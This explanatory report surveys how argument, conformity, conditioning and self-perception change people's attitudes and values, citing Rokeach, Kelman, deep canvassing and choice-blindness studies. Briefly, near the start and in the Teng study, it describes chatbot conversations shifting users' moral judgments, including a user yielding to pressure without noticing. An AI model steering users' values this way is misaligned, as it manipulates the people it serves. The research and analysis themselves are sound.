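# Persuasion, Manipulation and Hypnosis as Ways of Changing a Person's Values

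## What a value is and what counts as changing one

Persuasion, manipulation and hypnosis are ways for one person to influence what another thinks, feels or does. Advertisers and politicians mostly want a purchase or a vote. Preachers, therapists and parents often want a lasting change in what the other person cares about. Psychologists have studied whether people's values can be changed by argument, by suggestion under hypnosis, or by controlling where they live and whom they talk to. Philosophers have argued over when it is wrong to change someone's values in these ways. Computer scientists study the subject too, now that chatbots hold long conversations with very large numbers of people.

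People use the following terms loosely, so this report defines them here. *Persuasion* is any attempt to change what someone believes, values or does through communication, while leaving them able to refuse. *Coercion* secures compliance by force or threat. Coercion alone usually leaves values unchanged. For example, someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint still cares about property as much as before. *Manipulation* bypasses or corrupts a person's judgment, although philosophers dispute the exact definition. *Suggestion* is communication that leads a person to have an experience or response that seems to happen by itself. In hypnosis, one person gives suggestions and another agrees to respond to them.

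### Beliefs, attitudes and values

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with an AI assistant, describes someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a local forest. The case helps distinguish states of mind that people often confuse. Suppose a resident thinks that endangered species live in the forest. That is a belief, which is either true or false. Her opposition to the project is an attitude, a favorable or unfavorable evaluation of one particular thing. If she thinks the council would do wrong to approve it, she has made a moral judgment about a particular act. Wanting to walk in the forest on Sunday is a desire. Her concern for nature, which underlies most of these, is a value: a general guiding principle by which she also judges fishing quotas, her own heating and a mine on another continent. *AI and My Values*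 (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) defines values as what a person deems important, beliefs as what they view as true, and preferences as what they select over something else.

A person's value judgment can change without her values changing. If the resident becomes convinced that the forest is degraded scrubland, she may drop her opposition while caring about nature as much as before. Sharma and colleagues also describe a case in which she has the facts right but yields to pressure in the conversation without noticing, and concludes that economic needs should override environmental protection. They call this value judgment inauthentic because it does not match her values. An observer who heard only her final answer could not distinguish these two cases from each other or from a real change in her values.

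Many psychologists follow the definition of a value given by Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles. Values are tied to feelings, so people who prize independence become agitated when something threatens it. Decisions depend on trade-offs among several values rather than on any single one. Going to church, for example, may express tradition and conformity at the expense of pleasure and self-direction. People usually don't notice any of this, but Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, writes that values enter awareness when an action has conflicting implications for different things a person cherishes.

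Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Fairness belongs mostly under universalism, which includes equality and social justice. He arranges the ten in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Power, for example, is near achievement and far from universalism. Researchers can use this arrangement to check whether a person's values have really changed. Someone who has come to care more about power would probably also care a little more about achievement and less about universalism.

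Because values form an order of priority, few people gain an entirely new one or lose one altogether. Nearly everyone agrees that fairness and loyalty to family matter, but an influence could plausibly change which one a person puts first when the two conflict.

### Ends, means and second-order desires

A person can value something for itself or for what it brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it gives them pleasure. Eventually the answer has to be that something is just good, and that thing is good for its own sake. The entry is about what is truly good, but the same questions can be asked about what a particular person cares about. Someone may prize wealth only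 because she thinks it will keep her family safe. If she learns that it won't, she may care less about wealth while still caring just as much about her family's safety. A questionnaire on which she rated wealth as less important than last year would not show whether she had changed what she values for itself or only her belief about what wealth brings.

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires from second-order ones. According to course notes from Pomona College, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A doctor might want to feel his addicted patients' craving in order to understand them, without ever wanting it to move him to take the drug. When someone does want a particular desire to move them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order *volition*. In his examples, an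 unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes his craving did not move him to, while a willing addict has the same craving and is delighted with it. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never considers whether he wants the craving to move him.

Addicts show that a motive can be strong and settled and still feel foreign to the person who has it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a motive someone's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes Frankfurt's account, which looks to a person's desires about their desires, and Gary Watson's, which looks to their judgments about which actions are worth performing. Both accounts leave room for *endorsement*, a person's approval, on reflection, of having a value or of how they came to have it. Whether endorsement makes a change of values legitimate is also disputed, because the influence that produced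 the value may have produced the approval too.

### How psychologists measure values, and how much the answers move

An older questionnaire, by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, had people rank two lists of 18 values from most to least important. Schwartz instead has people rate each value. In the full version of his survey, they rate 57 items as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Some people rate everything high, so analysts usually correct for each person's average rating, which leaves the order of their priorities. For people who find abstract words difficult, Schwartz wrote short portraits, such as a man for whom it is important to be rich and own expensive things, and respondents say how much this person is like them. Another advantage of the portraits is that they don't reveal that the survey is about values.

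Schwartz explains why inferring values from opinions, though easier, leads to errors. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart classified people as "materialists" or "postmaterialists" by the goals they chose for their country, one of which was fighting rising prices. When other researchers replaced that goal with creating more jobs, the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. A change in answers to such a question could therefore reflect inflation rather than a change in values.

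One weakness of self-reports is that people may claim values they don't hold, which Schwartz calls lip service. He replies that people's stated priorities relate in the expected ways to how they vote, what they study, what they buy and whether they cooperate. In Finland and Israel, the wish to look good was also unrelated to how important people said their values were. These findings are decent evidence that the questionnaires measure real differences between people, but weaker evidence that a change in one person's answers an hour after someone argued with them reflects a change in their values.

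People's answers to surveys about their values shift over time even when nobody is trying to change those values. Researchers usually measure this as a correlation between two surveys of the same people, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else and 0 that the early answers didn't help predict the later ones. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) puts the average from earlier studies at 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) reports almost the same correlation, 0.55 over two years among 2,875 Australian adults, compared with 0.75 for personality traits.

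These figures probably understate how stable values are. Few people change their principles much in six weeks, so the six-week figure of 0.75 likely falls short of 1 mostly because of noise, such as haste, mood or reading a word differently the second time. Dividing the longer-term figure of 0.56 by 0.75 to correct for this noise raises it to about 0.75. The correction is only approximate because the two figures come from different samples.

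The average also hides differences by importance. Lake and colleagues found that most values were more stable when people considered them more important, though the pattern was less clear for benevolence and security. For power over resources, the correlation was 0.92 around the 80th percentile of importance and only 0.25 around the 20th. Across all twenty values in their survey, the average at the 80th percentile was 0.77, about the same as for personality traits. Lake and colleagues expect strongly held values to be correspondingly hard to change on purpose. So shifting a value that participants barely held shows much less than shifting one near the top of their list. In *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, other people's reports of someone's values were no less stable over three years than the person's own, so the stability doesn't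 seem to be only consistency in how people describe themselves.

Correlations cannot show whether everyone's values are moving in the same direction; that requires long panel studies. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed two groups of Germans for 18 and 26 years and found that values kept changing up to about age 40, though more slowly than in youth. Concern for others and for order rose with age, while concern for status and success fell. Smallenbroek and Stanciu also found that values changed within individuals in a study of 10,860 Dutch adults, and that they changed more in younger adults. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* cites Schwartz's list of causes: events that affect a whole society, such as war or economic crisis; physical aging; and life events such as marrying or retiring. Adult values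 do change, then, but usually over years or after some upheaval, so a report of as much change from a single conversation would be unusual.

### Four tests for a change of values

If a value is a principle that holds across situations, a change in it should show up in cases that nobody discussed while the person was being influenced. This is the most informative of the tests, and it is easy to run because a researcher only has to add some questions on other subjects.

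A change in values should also last. No particular number of weeks marks the boundary, but a shift that is gone by the next morning was a mood or a concession. A shift that remains after a month could equally be a new value or a well-remembered opinion, so duration shows little unless the change has also spread.

A change in values should show in what the person does when something is at stake. But unchanged behavior is hard to interpret, because values compete. Someone who has come to care more about fairness may still keep quiet about a colleague's promotion because she cares more about her job. The link between values and behavior is also weak for values a person ranks low. Lake and colleagues describe earlier work in which the importance people gave to tradition correlated 0.63 with traditional behavior a year later near the top of the importance range, and 0.22 near the bottom.

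Finally, the person should endorse the motive for it to count as a value. The unwilling addict shows why this test belongs in psychology, even though it may seem more a matter of ethics. He pursues the drug for years, in all sorts of situations and despite serious losses, so his motive passes every other test, but it would still be odd to say that he *values* the drug. The endorsement test is easier to pass than it looks, because people tend to approve of the priorities they already have and can say so without reflecting on them.

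### A manager's favor to a relative

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), participants read about a manager who promotes his relative despite her poor performance. They rated how immoral the promotion was on a nine-point scale, discussed it with a chatbot, and rated it again. Suppose one participant, Anna, rates it 8 before the conversation and 6 after.

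She may have learned a fact, or something she takes for one, such as that the relative was ill during her bad year and had an excellent record before it. Then her belief about the case has changed, but she cares about fairness as much as before. Or she may accept that owners of small family firms can promote whomever they like. That changes her verdict on this case, and perhaps on family firms in general, but she will still condemn a civil servant who does the same. We would expect her to be milder toward an examiner who raises a friend's grade or a referee who favors his home town, and to feel fewer scruples when handing out jobs herself, only if she has come to care less about fairness.

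Alternatively, Anna may care about fairness as much as before but have come to care more about family. One question about one manager cannot distinguish this from her caring less about fairness. A question about an examiner who takes money from a stranger would, because no family loyalty is involved. If Anna judges the examiner as harshly as she would have before, she probably still cares as much about fairness and has become more loyal to family.

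Her rating may also have changed even though her morals did not, since people's ratings can vary when they give them twice. To account for this, experimenters use a *control group*, people who go through the same procedure without the element being tested, or they compare each participant with themselves. Teng and colleagues did the latter by having every participant also discuss some scenarios with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. In the main analysis, the average rating of those scenarios was 5.40 both before and after the conversation.

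The size of a change is often reported as an *effect size* in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical spread between people. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.49 to 7.10, about four tenths of a point on a nine-point scale. Teng and colleagues report this as an effect size of 0.735, which sounds much larger because the starting ratings lay close together, with a standard deviation of about three quarters of a point. The formula also matters, since dividing the drop by that starting spread gives only about 0.5. Both the raw change and the effect size are valid, but a reader who sees only the effect size may imagine that people reversed their moral views, when most still thought the manager had behaved badly.

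A control condition does not rule out that Anna is being obliging. *Demand characteristics* are cues from which participants can guess what an experimenter hopes to find, and so supply it. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* traces the idea to Martin Orne, who noticed how helpful his research participants were. They believed in science and tried to be a "good subject." How much this distorts results is uncertain. In one experiment from *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, participants decided how much of a dollar to send to someone else. Hints led 57 percent of one group to think that the researchers predicted generous gifts, compared with 7 percent of a group given the opposite hints. Yet the amounts the two groups sent differed by only a few cents, no more than chance would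 explain. That is reassuring about choices that cost participants money. It is less reassuring about Anna's moral rating, because changing it costs her no money and she gives it just after a conversation partner has spent several minutes arguing for a different number.

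## How argument can change values

A problem usually credited to the Scottish philosopher David Hume suggests that argument shouldn't be able to change someone's values, even though it looks like the most straightforward way to do so. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume held that reason can establish what is true and what leads to what, but that neither discovery moves a person who doesn't already want something. News that a bridge is unsafe makes a traveler turn back only if she wants to live. Hume even held that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched makes no error of reasoning. If he is right, arguments can help people get what they value but can't change what they value for its own sake.

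Hume thought that a passion resting on a false belief gives way once the person sees that the belief is false. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he added that people often need much reasoning, with careful distinctions and comparisons, before they can respond to something with the right feeling. So even a follower of Hume can accept that arguments change what people care about, provided each argument draws on something they already care about.

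### What an argument can work on

A father may value obedience in his children only because he believes that obedient children grow into safe and successful adults. Evidence that they don't may lead him to value obedience less, in other families as well as his own. If he instead values obedience for its own sake, the same evidence gives him no reason to change.

Perhaps he also wants his children to think for themselves, and has never noticed that he punishes them when they do. Someone who points this out exposes a conflict between two of his values. He could settle it either way, but he may well end up ranking them differently.

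People also hold principles that cover more cases than they have thought about. The philosopher James Rachels argued that nearly everyone already thinks it wrong to cause pain without a good reason, that factory farms cause animals great pain, and that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested the effect of teaching such arguments. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to read and discuss an article on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Afterwards, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52 to 45 percent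 in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. This is good evidence that the classes affected what students did as well as what they said. But the study covered only one practice, so the students may have applied an old concern about suffering to a new case without coming to care more about it.

Sometimes a person undervalues a thing because she has little idea what it is like. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), counted imagination as part of deliberation, since someone who pictures an outcome in detail may gain or lose a desire for it. A vivid account of life with a disability, or in a monastery, gives the listener information about the thing she is judging, even though it has no premises and conclusion. But a vivid account can be misleading, and vividness may also add less than people expect. In a follow-up to the meat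 study, half of the 730 students also watched footage of factory farms, which made no detectable difference to their opinions.

### Stevenson's persuasive definitions

In *Ethics and Language* (1944), the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude to explain why some moral disputes end and others don't. Two people may take opposite sides on the death penalty because they disagree about whether it deters murder. Evidence about deterrence might then bring them together, and Stevenson called using such evidence a rational method. If they agree on every relevant fact and still differ, only what he called persuasive methods remain, such as emotionally charged words, metaphor and tone of voice. His use of "persuasive" is narrower than the ordinary one because it excludes giving reasons.

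One of these methods is the persuasive definition, which changes what a word describes while keeping the approval or disapproval that people attach to it. Stevenson imagined a community that admires "culture," meaning wide reading and familiarity with the arts. One member, who cares more about imagination, tells the others that the *true* meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity, and that reading is only its outward sign. If they accept this, they will start to admire an uneducated man with a lively imagination and think less of a well-read man without one, though they have learned nothing new about reading or imagination. The word "true" makes a proposal about what to admire sound like a discovery about what they already admired. He could also defend the proposal, for instance by arguing that reading without imagination does nobody any good, which would give them a reason they could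 examine.

Stevenson's division follows Hume in assuming that reasons can change attitudes only by changing beliefs about facts. The philosopher Derek Parfit disagreed. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, though he has no false beliefs about agony or the calendar. Parfit thought him irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to mind a pain less. Someone who told him this would be arguing about what to care about, without disputing any facts or means.

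A follower of Hume can answer that this argument would move the man only if he already wants his concerns to make sense together. She can add that real disputes, such as those over liberty and equality, are never so one-sided. Both sides can still expect arguments to lead many people to give up a priority they find they can't defend. They disagree about whether someone who hears the argument and isn't persuaded has made a mistake.

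### Rokeach's self-confrontation experiments

Knowing an argument well does little by itself to change a person's opinion. *Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change* (Greenwald, 1968) describes an experiment in which participants read twelve short arguments about American foreign aid, six on each side. Some memorized only the favorable arguments and others only the unfavorable ones. They recalled about ten times as many of the arguments they had studied as of the rest, but the groups' opinions of foreign aid did not differ, either immediately afterward or a week later. Greenwald proposed that persuasion depends on what people think in response to an argument.

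Milton Rokeach, who devised the older ranking questionnaire, designed an experiment to provoke such a response. He wanted to make people aware of inconsistencies they already had, whereas other researchers had created inconsistencies by getting people to act against their attitudes or by telling them that people they respected disagreed with them. He also targeted values rather than attitudes, because he thought a person has thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values, which largely determine the attitudes.

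*Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974) describes the procedure. Students at Michigan State University ranked 18 values and guessed how their fellow students would rank them. They then saw the actual average ranking from 298 students, in which freedom came first and equality eleventh. The experimenter commented that students apparently cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. Next, each participant stated a position on the civil rights movement and saw a second table, in which students who had joined civil rights demonstrations ranked equality fifth, sympathizers who had not taken part ranked it eleventh, and opponents ranked it seventeenth. The experimenter suggested that the opponents perhaps wanted freedom for themselves and were indifferent to everyone else's. Finally, the participants compared their own rankings with the table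 and marked which of their rankings they were satisfied with. A control group only ranked the values.

Three weeks later, the participants had moved equality up by an average of 1.9 places out of 18, compared with 0.7 in the control group. After 15 to 17 months, the figures were 2.7 and 0.3. Freedom also rose by about one and a half places. Attitudes toward civil rights were no more favorable at three weeks but clearly more so at the later sessions. The researchers also observed behavior, in some cases up to 21 months after the session. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sent the students letters inviting them to join for a dollar, and those who had undergone the procedure joined significantly more often than the control group.

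These results pass two of the tests for a change of values better than most. The change lasted more than a year, and people are unlikely to have answered another organization's letter months later just to please an experimenter. The delay in attitudes is also what we would expect from Rokeach's theory if attitudes gradually follow values. It is less clear whether the change spread to new topics, because the NAACP works on the same issue that the second table covered.

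The cause of the change is less certain. McLellan, following Rokeach, thinks that most students saw themselves as fair-minded, became dissatisfied with themselves when they discovered that they had ranked equality low, and reordered their values to match their self-image. If so, an experimenter can move values only in directions that fit how people already see themselves. McLellan tested which parts of the procedure were necessary, using 300 students. When he left out either the other students' rankings or the experimenter's interpretation, neither equality nor freedom rose significantly. He thinks participants needed the other students' rankings to trust that the words on the list captured what they cared about.

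Conformity would also explain why the rankings mattered, and it fits the result for freedom fairly well. Freedom rose even though the experimenter had implied, if anything, that students ranked it too high. The first table showed freedom in first place because it had the best average rank, but a typical student put it nearer fifth, so many would have thought they valued it less than their peers did. Conformity to the average student can't explain the rise in equality, which the same table showed in eleventh place. Some participants may instead have been imitating the demonstrators in the second table.

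The choice of topic seems to have mattered as much as the method. In one variation, Michigan State students read an argument that contrasted equality with happiness instead of freedom but was still about civil rights. Six weeks later they had moved equality up 2.3 places in their rankings, compared with 0.5 in a control group. Other students read the same argument applied to labor unions, with real figures on how union supporters and opponents ranked the two values, and moved equality up only 0.6 places. If exposing an inconsistency were enough, the union version should have worked too. Perhaps students around 1970 were more ashamed to look selfish about civil rights than about unions.

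Weddell (1971), in *The Functional Relationship Between Values, Attitudes, and Black Militancy*, used the method to try to get Black students at Southern University in Louisiana to rank "black value system" higher and "a world at peace" lower. Their rankings differed from a control group's immediately afterwards, but not three or six weeks later, so the students seem to have been giving the answers they thought were expected (demand characteristics). McLellan replies that these students had to demote a value they prized, and that nothing in their view of themselves required it. That may be right, but McLellan also admits that none of this research had measured how participants saw themselves, so the theory can explain almost any failure after the fact.

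Stevenson's work also suggests a reason to doubt that a higher ranking for equality shows a change in values. The experimenter in effect presented equality as *freedom for other people*, which is close to a persuasive definition. A student who accepted it might rank equality higher because the word now meant something more attractive to her, even though her priorities hadn't changed. This can't fully explain the results, since a new definition alone would hardly lead anyone to join the NAACP.

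Later researchers tested other values and settings. Hollen, in *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, argued for one end, "a world of beauty." His participants read part of a speech in which a well-known social psychologist gave reasons for caring more about it, and they ranked it higher afterwards. The change remained a month later, though only a nonrandom subgroup took the second test. Schwartz and Inbar-Saban (1988), in *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss*, first found that successful dieters, compared with unsuccessful ones, valued wisdom more than happiness. They then randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to learn about this difference, join a group discussion or receive no treatment. Those who learned about the difference lost the most weight.

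In 1979, Rokeach, Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Joel Grube used the method in a half-hour television program, *The Great American Values Test*, which urged viewers to reconsider how they ranked freedom, equality and a world of beauty. All three network stations in the Tri-Cities area of Washington State showed it at the same time. Nearby Yakima, which did not receive it, served as a comparison. Residents later got letters asking for donations to causes related to these values. Viewers who had watched without interruption gave more than people who had not seen the program, and they also ranked the values higher. But the researchers had not assigned them to watch to the end, and people who sit through a program about equality may already be more willing to give.

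### Arguments that fit the values people already have

Bardi and Goodwin, in *Dual Route to value change*, expect values to be harder to change than attitudes, because people see their values as central to who they are. A persuader who only wants support for a policy can more easily connect it to values the listener already holds, which psychologists call *moral reframing*. Jan Voelkel and Robb Willer found in 2019 that conservatives and moderates supported progressive economic platforms more when the platforms appealed to patriotism, family or tradition. In experiments by Matthew Feinberg and Willer, few participants reframed their arguments unprompted, even when they could win a cash prize for being persuasive.

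A conservative who comes to support a higher minimum wage because it helps families has changed an attitude. She probably cares no more about economic equality than before, and would not be persuaded to support an egalitarian policy that did nothing for families. Someone who reads only that the argument "appealed to her values" and that she "changed her mind" could easily think her values had changed. Rokeach's experiments are an intermediate case, because he appealed to the students' picture of themselves as fair to make them give more importance to a value they had ranked low.

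Ordinary online arguments seem to persuade mostly through a fit between the two people's values. In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions they are willing to reconsider. Posters who change their view award a symbol called a delta to the commenter who persuaded them. The data covered 23,095 users from 2013 to 2015, and 91 percent of them never earned a delta. The researchers used a language model to rate which of 19 values each person endorsed or opposed in each conversation, then measured how far apart the two people's expressed values were at the start and at the end.

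Commenters were more successful with posters whose values were already close to theirs. Successful conversations also tended to end with the two people expressing more similar values. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh take this to mean that good persuaders increasingly emphasize what the other person cares about, and they found that commenters could succeed without departing much from the values they usually expressed. But the final measure covers both people's comments, so some of the convergence may have come from the posters. Successful conversations were also longer, which gave people more opportunities to mention values. The researchers did not adjust for length because they thought a longer exchange may be part of how two people come to agree. A delta shows that someone changed a view on one topic, perhaps after learning a fact, and nobody checked whether their values had changed a month later.

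### Deep canvassing

In deep canvassing, a slower kind of conversation developed by political campaigners, canvassers listen to a voter without judging, ask about the voter's experiences and share some of their own. Early evidence for the method was discredited in 2015, when *Science* retracted a much-publicized study of conversations about same-sex marriage. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had helped expose the problems with the study's data, then tested the method themselves in *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016). In Miami, 56 canvassers spoke with voters for about ten minutes about either transgender people or, in the control group, recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters to recall being judged for being different and to consider whether this helped them see what transgender people go through.

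Of the 501 voters who came to the door, those in the first group afterwards felt about ten points warmer toward transgender people on a hundred-point scale. The difference lasted at least three months. Support for a law against discrimination also rose, and it remained higher after voters heard opposing arguments. Strictly speaking, these are changes in attitudes rather than values. A voter who already believed in treating people decently may have extended that belief to a group she had not thought about, much as Rachels wanted his readers to do with animals.

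Larger trials found smaller effects. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman report three experiments with 6,869 voters in seven places, on attitudes toward unauthorized immigrants and transgender people. The effect in the first experiment was 0.08 standard deviations and lasted at least four months. That is small, but few campaign methods have any measurable effect after so long. When canvassers in the same experiment made the same arguments without exchanging stories, there was no detectable effect on voters' policy views or prejudice. Later experiments by Kalla and Broockman suggest that the most useful part is hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group.

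## How feeling, conformity and one's own words change attitudes without argument

Attitudes can also change without argument. An influencer can pair a thing with a feeling, let a person know what others think of it, or get her to say something from which she infers her own opinion.

### Pairing a thing with a feeling

In *evaluative conditioning*, a researcher repeatedly pairs something people have no strong feelings about with something they already like or dislike. People then tend to like the neutral thing more if it was paired with something pleasant, and less if it was paired with something unpleasant. In 1958, Arthur and Carolyn Staats showed students the names of nationalities, each followed by a spoken word. Some students heard pleasant words after "Dutch" and unpleasant ones after "Swedish," and others heard the reverse. The students then rated the nationality paired with pleasant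 words as more pleasant, though they had learned nothing about Dutch or Swedish people.

Monte Page objected in 1969 that the students in the Staats experiments may have noticed the pattern and given the ratings they thought the experimenters wanted. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, list the experiments among several famous studies called into question because of demand characteristics. They add that a participant who guesses the hypothesis isn't necessarily faking, because an expectation can really change what someone feels. A 2010 review by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues found that such pairings had an average effect of about half a standard deviation, and that the effect was larger among people who were aware of the pairings.

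The feeling can come from an event that never happened. Howe, Anderson and Dewhurst (2019), in *False memories, but not false beliefs, affect implicit attitudes for food preferences*, gave British students feedback supposedly based on their earlier answers. For most, it included a false statement that they had loved a certain vegetable, such as broccoli, the first time they tried it. They then imagined the scene in detail. Students who came to believe the statement said they liked the vegetable more than before. Those who also reported remembering the event showed more liking on a reaction-time test, which is harder to fake than a questionnaire.

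These results all concern attitudes, such as those toward a nationality or a vegetable, and so do experiments in which hypnotists attach disgust to an ordinary word. Pairing could in principle also change how someone feels about the name of a value. A woman who often heard the word "tradition" alongside unpleasant things might rank it lower on a questionnaire. But her values would have changed only if she also cared less about her family's customs when nobody used the word.

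### Conforming to other people

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length, after several accomplices had confidently given the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland with groups of five accomplices and one real participant. When the accomplices were wrong, participants gave a wrong answer 33 percent of the time, or 25 percent if they earned a franc for each correct answer.

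The groups also answered five political questions. When the accomplices said that trade unions should have more power, 72 percent of participants agreed, compared with 29 percent when the accomplices said the opposite. The average difference across the five questions was 38 percentage points. But participants answered aloud in front of the group, and nobody asked them again in private. Franzen and Mader also point out that participants may rarely have thought about these questions before.

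The American psychologist Herbert Kelman wanted to know when going along with others turns into agreeing with them. Kelman (1953), in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, observed that some people conform outwardly to a group's norms without accepting them, while others begin by conforming and gradually come to believe. In 1958, he distinguished three processes by which people accept influence:

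- *Compliance* means going along in order to gain a reward or avoid a punishment. The person expresses the view only when whoever controls the reward is likely to find out.
- *Identification* means taking on a view because it belongs to a relationship or role that matters to the person, as a recruit may take on the opinions of his regiment. He believes it in private too, but it depends on his continuing to care about the regiment.
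- *Internalization* means accepting a view because its content fits the person's own values. She will then express it whenever the subject comes up, whoever is listening.

Kelman tested the distinction at a Black college in 1954, shortly before the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. Students heard a recorded speaker argue that some private Black colleges should remain all Black whatever the Court decided. Kelman introduced the speaker to some students as a man who controlled money for their college, to others as an admired student leader, and to others as an expert on the subject. Students who had heard the man with the money agreed with him more when they expected him to see their answers than when they answered anonymously. Those who had heard the student leader agreed with him even anonymously, but agreed less a week or two later in a different setting. Those who had heard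 the expert kept agreeing with him in all three situations.

Compliance can't change a value by itself, because the person has only changed what she says. Internalization lasts longest, but Kelman defined it by its fit with values the person already holds, so it usually gives her a new attitude that serves her old values. It might still change her priorities if the new view suits some of her values and conflicts with others. Identification seems the most likely way for a person to adopt an unfamiliar value. Someone who joins a religious order because she admires its members may adopt their priorities before she has her own reasons for them. If she leaves after a year and drops those priorities, they depended on the relationship, but if she keeps them for decades, she has probably internalized them since.

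Conformity can sincerely change a person's opinion, but only for a few days. In *Conformity to the opinions of other people*, Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014) had Chinese students rate the attractiveness of 280 faces on an eight-point scale. After each rating, the students saw what was supposedly the average rating from 200 other students, which differed from their own three times out of four. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, students who rated the faces again after one or three days had moved toward the supposed average, but those who did so after seven days or three months had not. The researchers conclude that the students saw the faces differently for a while, since mere public compliance would not have lasted until the next day.

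Nobody was tested between the third day and the seventh, so the effect could have lasted a little longer than three days. There is also little reason to expect the same limit for other opinions, because few people care much how attractive a stranger looks in a photograph, and nobody reminded the students of the group's view. In experiments on political attitudes, people who had heard a group's opinions still leaned toward them weeks later, though less so as time passed. The experiment with faces is evidence that an immediate shift can disappear within a week, but weaker evidence that conformity in general does.

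### Inferring one's own view from what one has said

In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant that a very dull task had been interesting. Those paid one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid twenty did. Festinger argued that people find it uncomfortable to contradict themselves (*cognitive dissonance*). Twenty dollars was a good enough excuse for the lie, but a student paid one dollar could feel better only by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad. Daryl Bem thought the result could be explained without discomfort. In his *self-perception theory*, people often work out their attitudes as an outsider would, by looking at what they have said and done. A student who praised the task for a dollar concludes that he must have liked it.

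Bem showed in 1967 that outsiders given only a description of such experiments could predict how the participants would respond, and he took this as support for his theory. Corneille and Lush cite the same work as a way to check for demand characteristics, because if outsiders can predict the responses, the participants may have worked out what the experimenter expected.

Swedish researchers got around this problem by giving people false evidence of what they had said. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. Others rated statements on current issues, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime. The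 researchers then asked participants to turn back to the first page, read out some of their answers and explain them. A slip of paper on that page had stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should be allowed to.

Participants noticed the change, or said afterwards that something had felt wrong, in 44 percent of cases for principles and 50 percent for issues. Sixty-nine percent of them accepted at least one reversed answer. Independent raters, who did not know which answers had been reversed, judged that 53 percent of participants had argued unequivocally against their original position at least once. Participants noticed more often when their original answer was extreme, but they still missed about a third of the reversals of answers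 at the ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

Of everything in these experiments, the statements about principles come closest to values, since ranking welfare above personal integrity is a general priority. But Hall and colleagues explained the trick to participants right after the interview and did not test them later. A person who explains a statement she believes she agreed with may only have shown that she can think of reasons for either side, as most of us can for welfare and privacy.

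In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues describe using a similar trick on voters during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. They asked people about 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, and secretly altered an average of 6.8 answers for each of 113 participants. When asked to explain some of the altered answers, participants corrected only 22 percent of them. The researchers then added up the answers to show which coalition each person favored, and 92 percent accepted a total that put them on the wrong side. Their voting intentions moved an average of 16 points toward that side on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points in a control group. One in ten switched coalitions. The paper also reports that 48 percent were willing to consider a switch, but this includes the 12 percent who were undecided both before and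 after.

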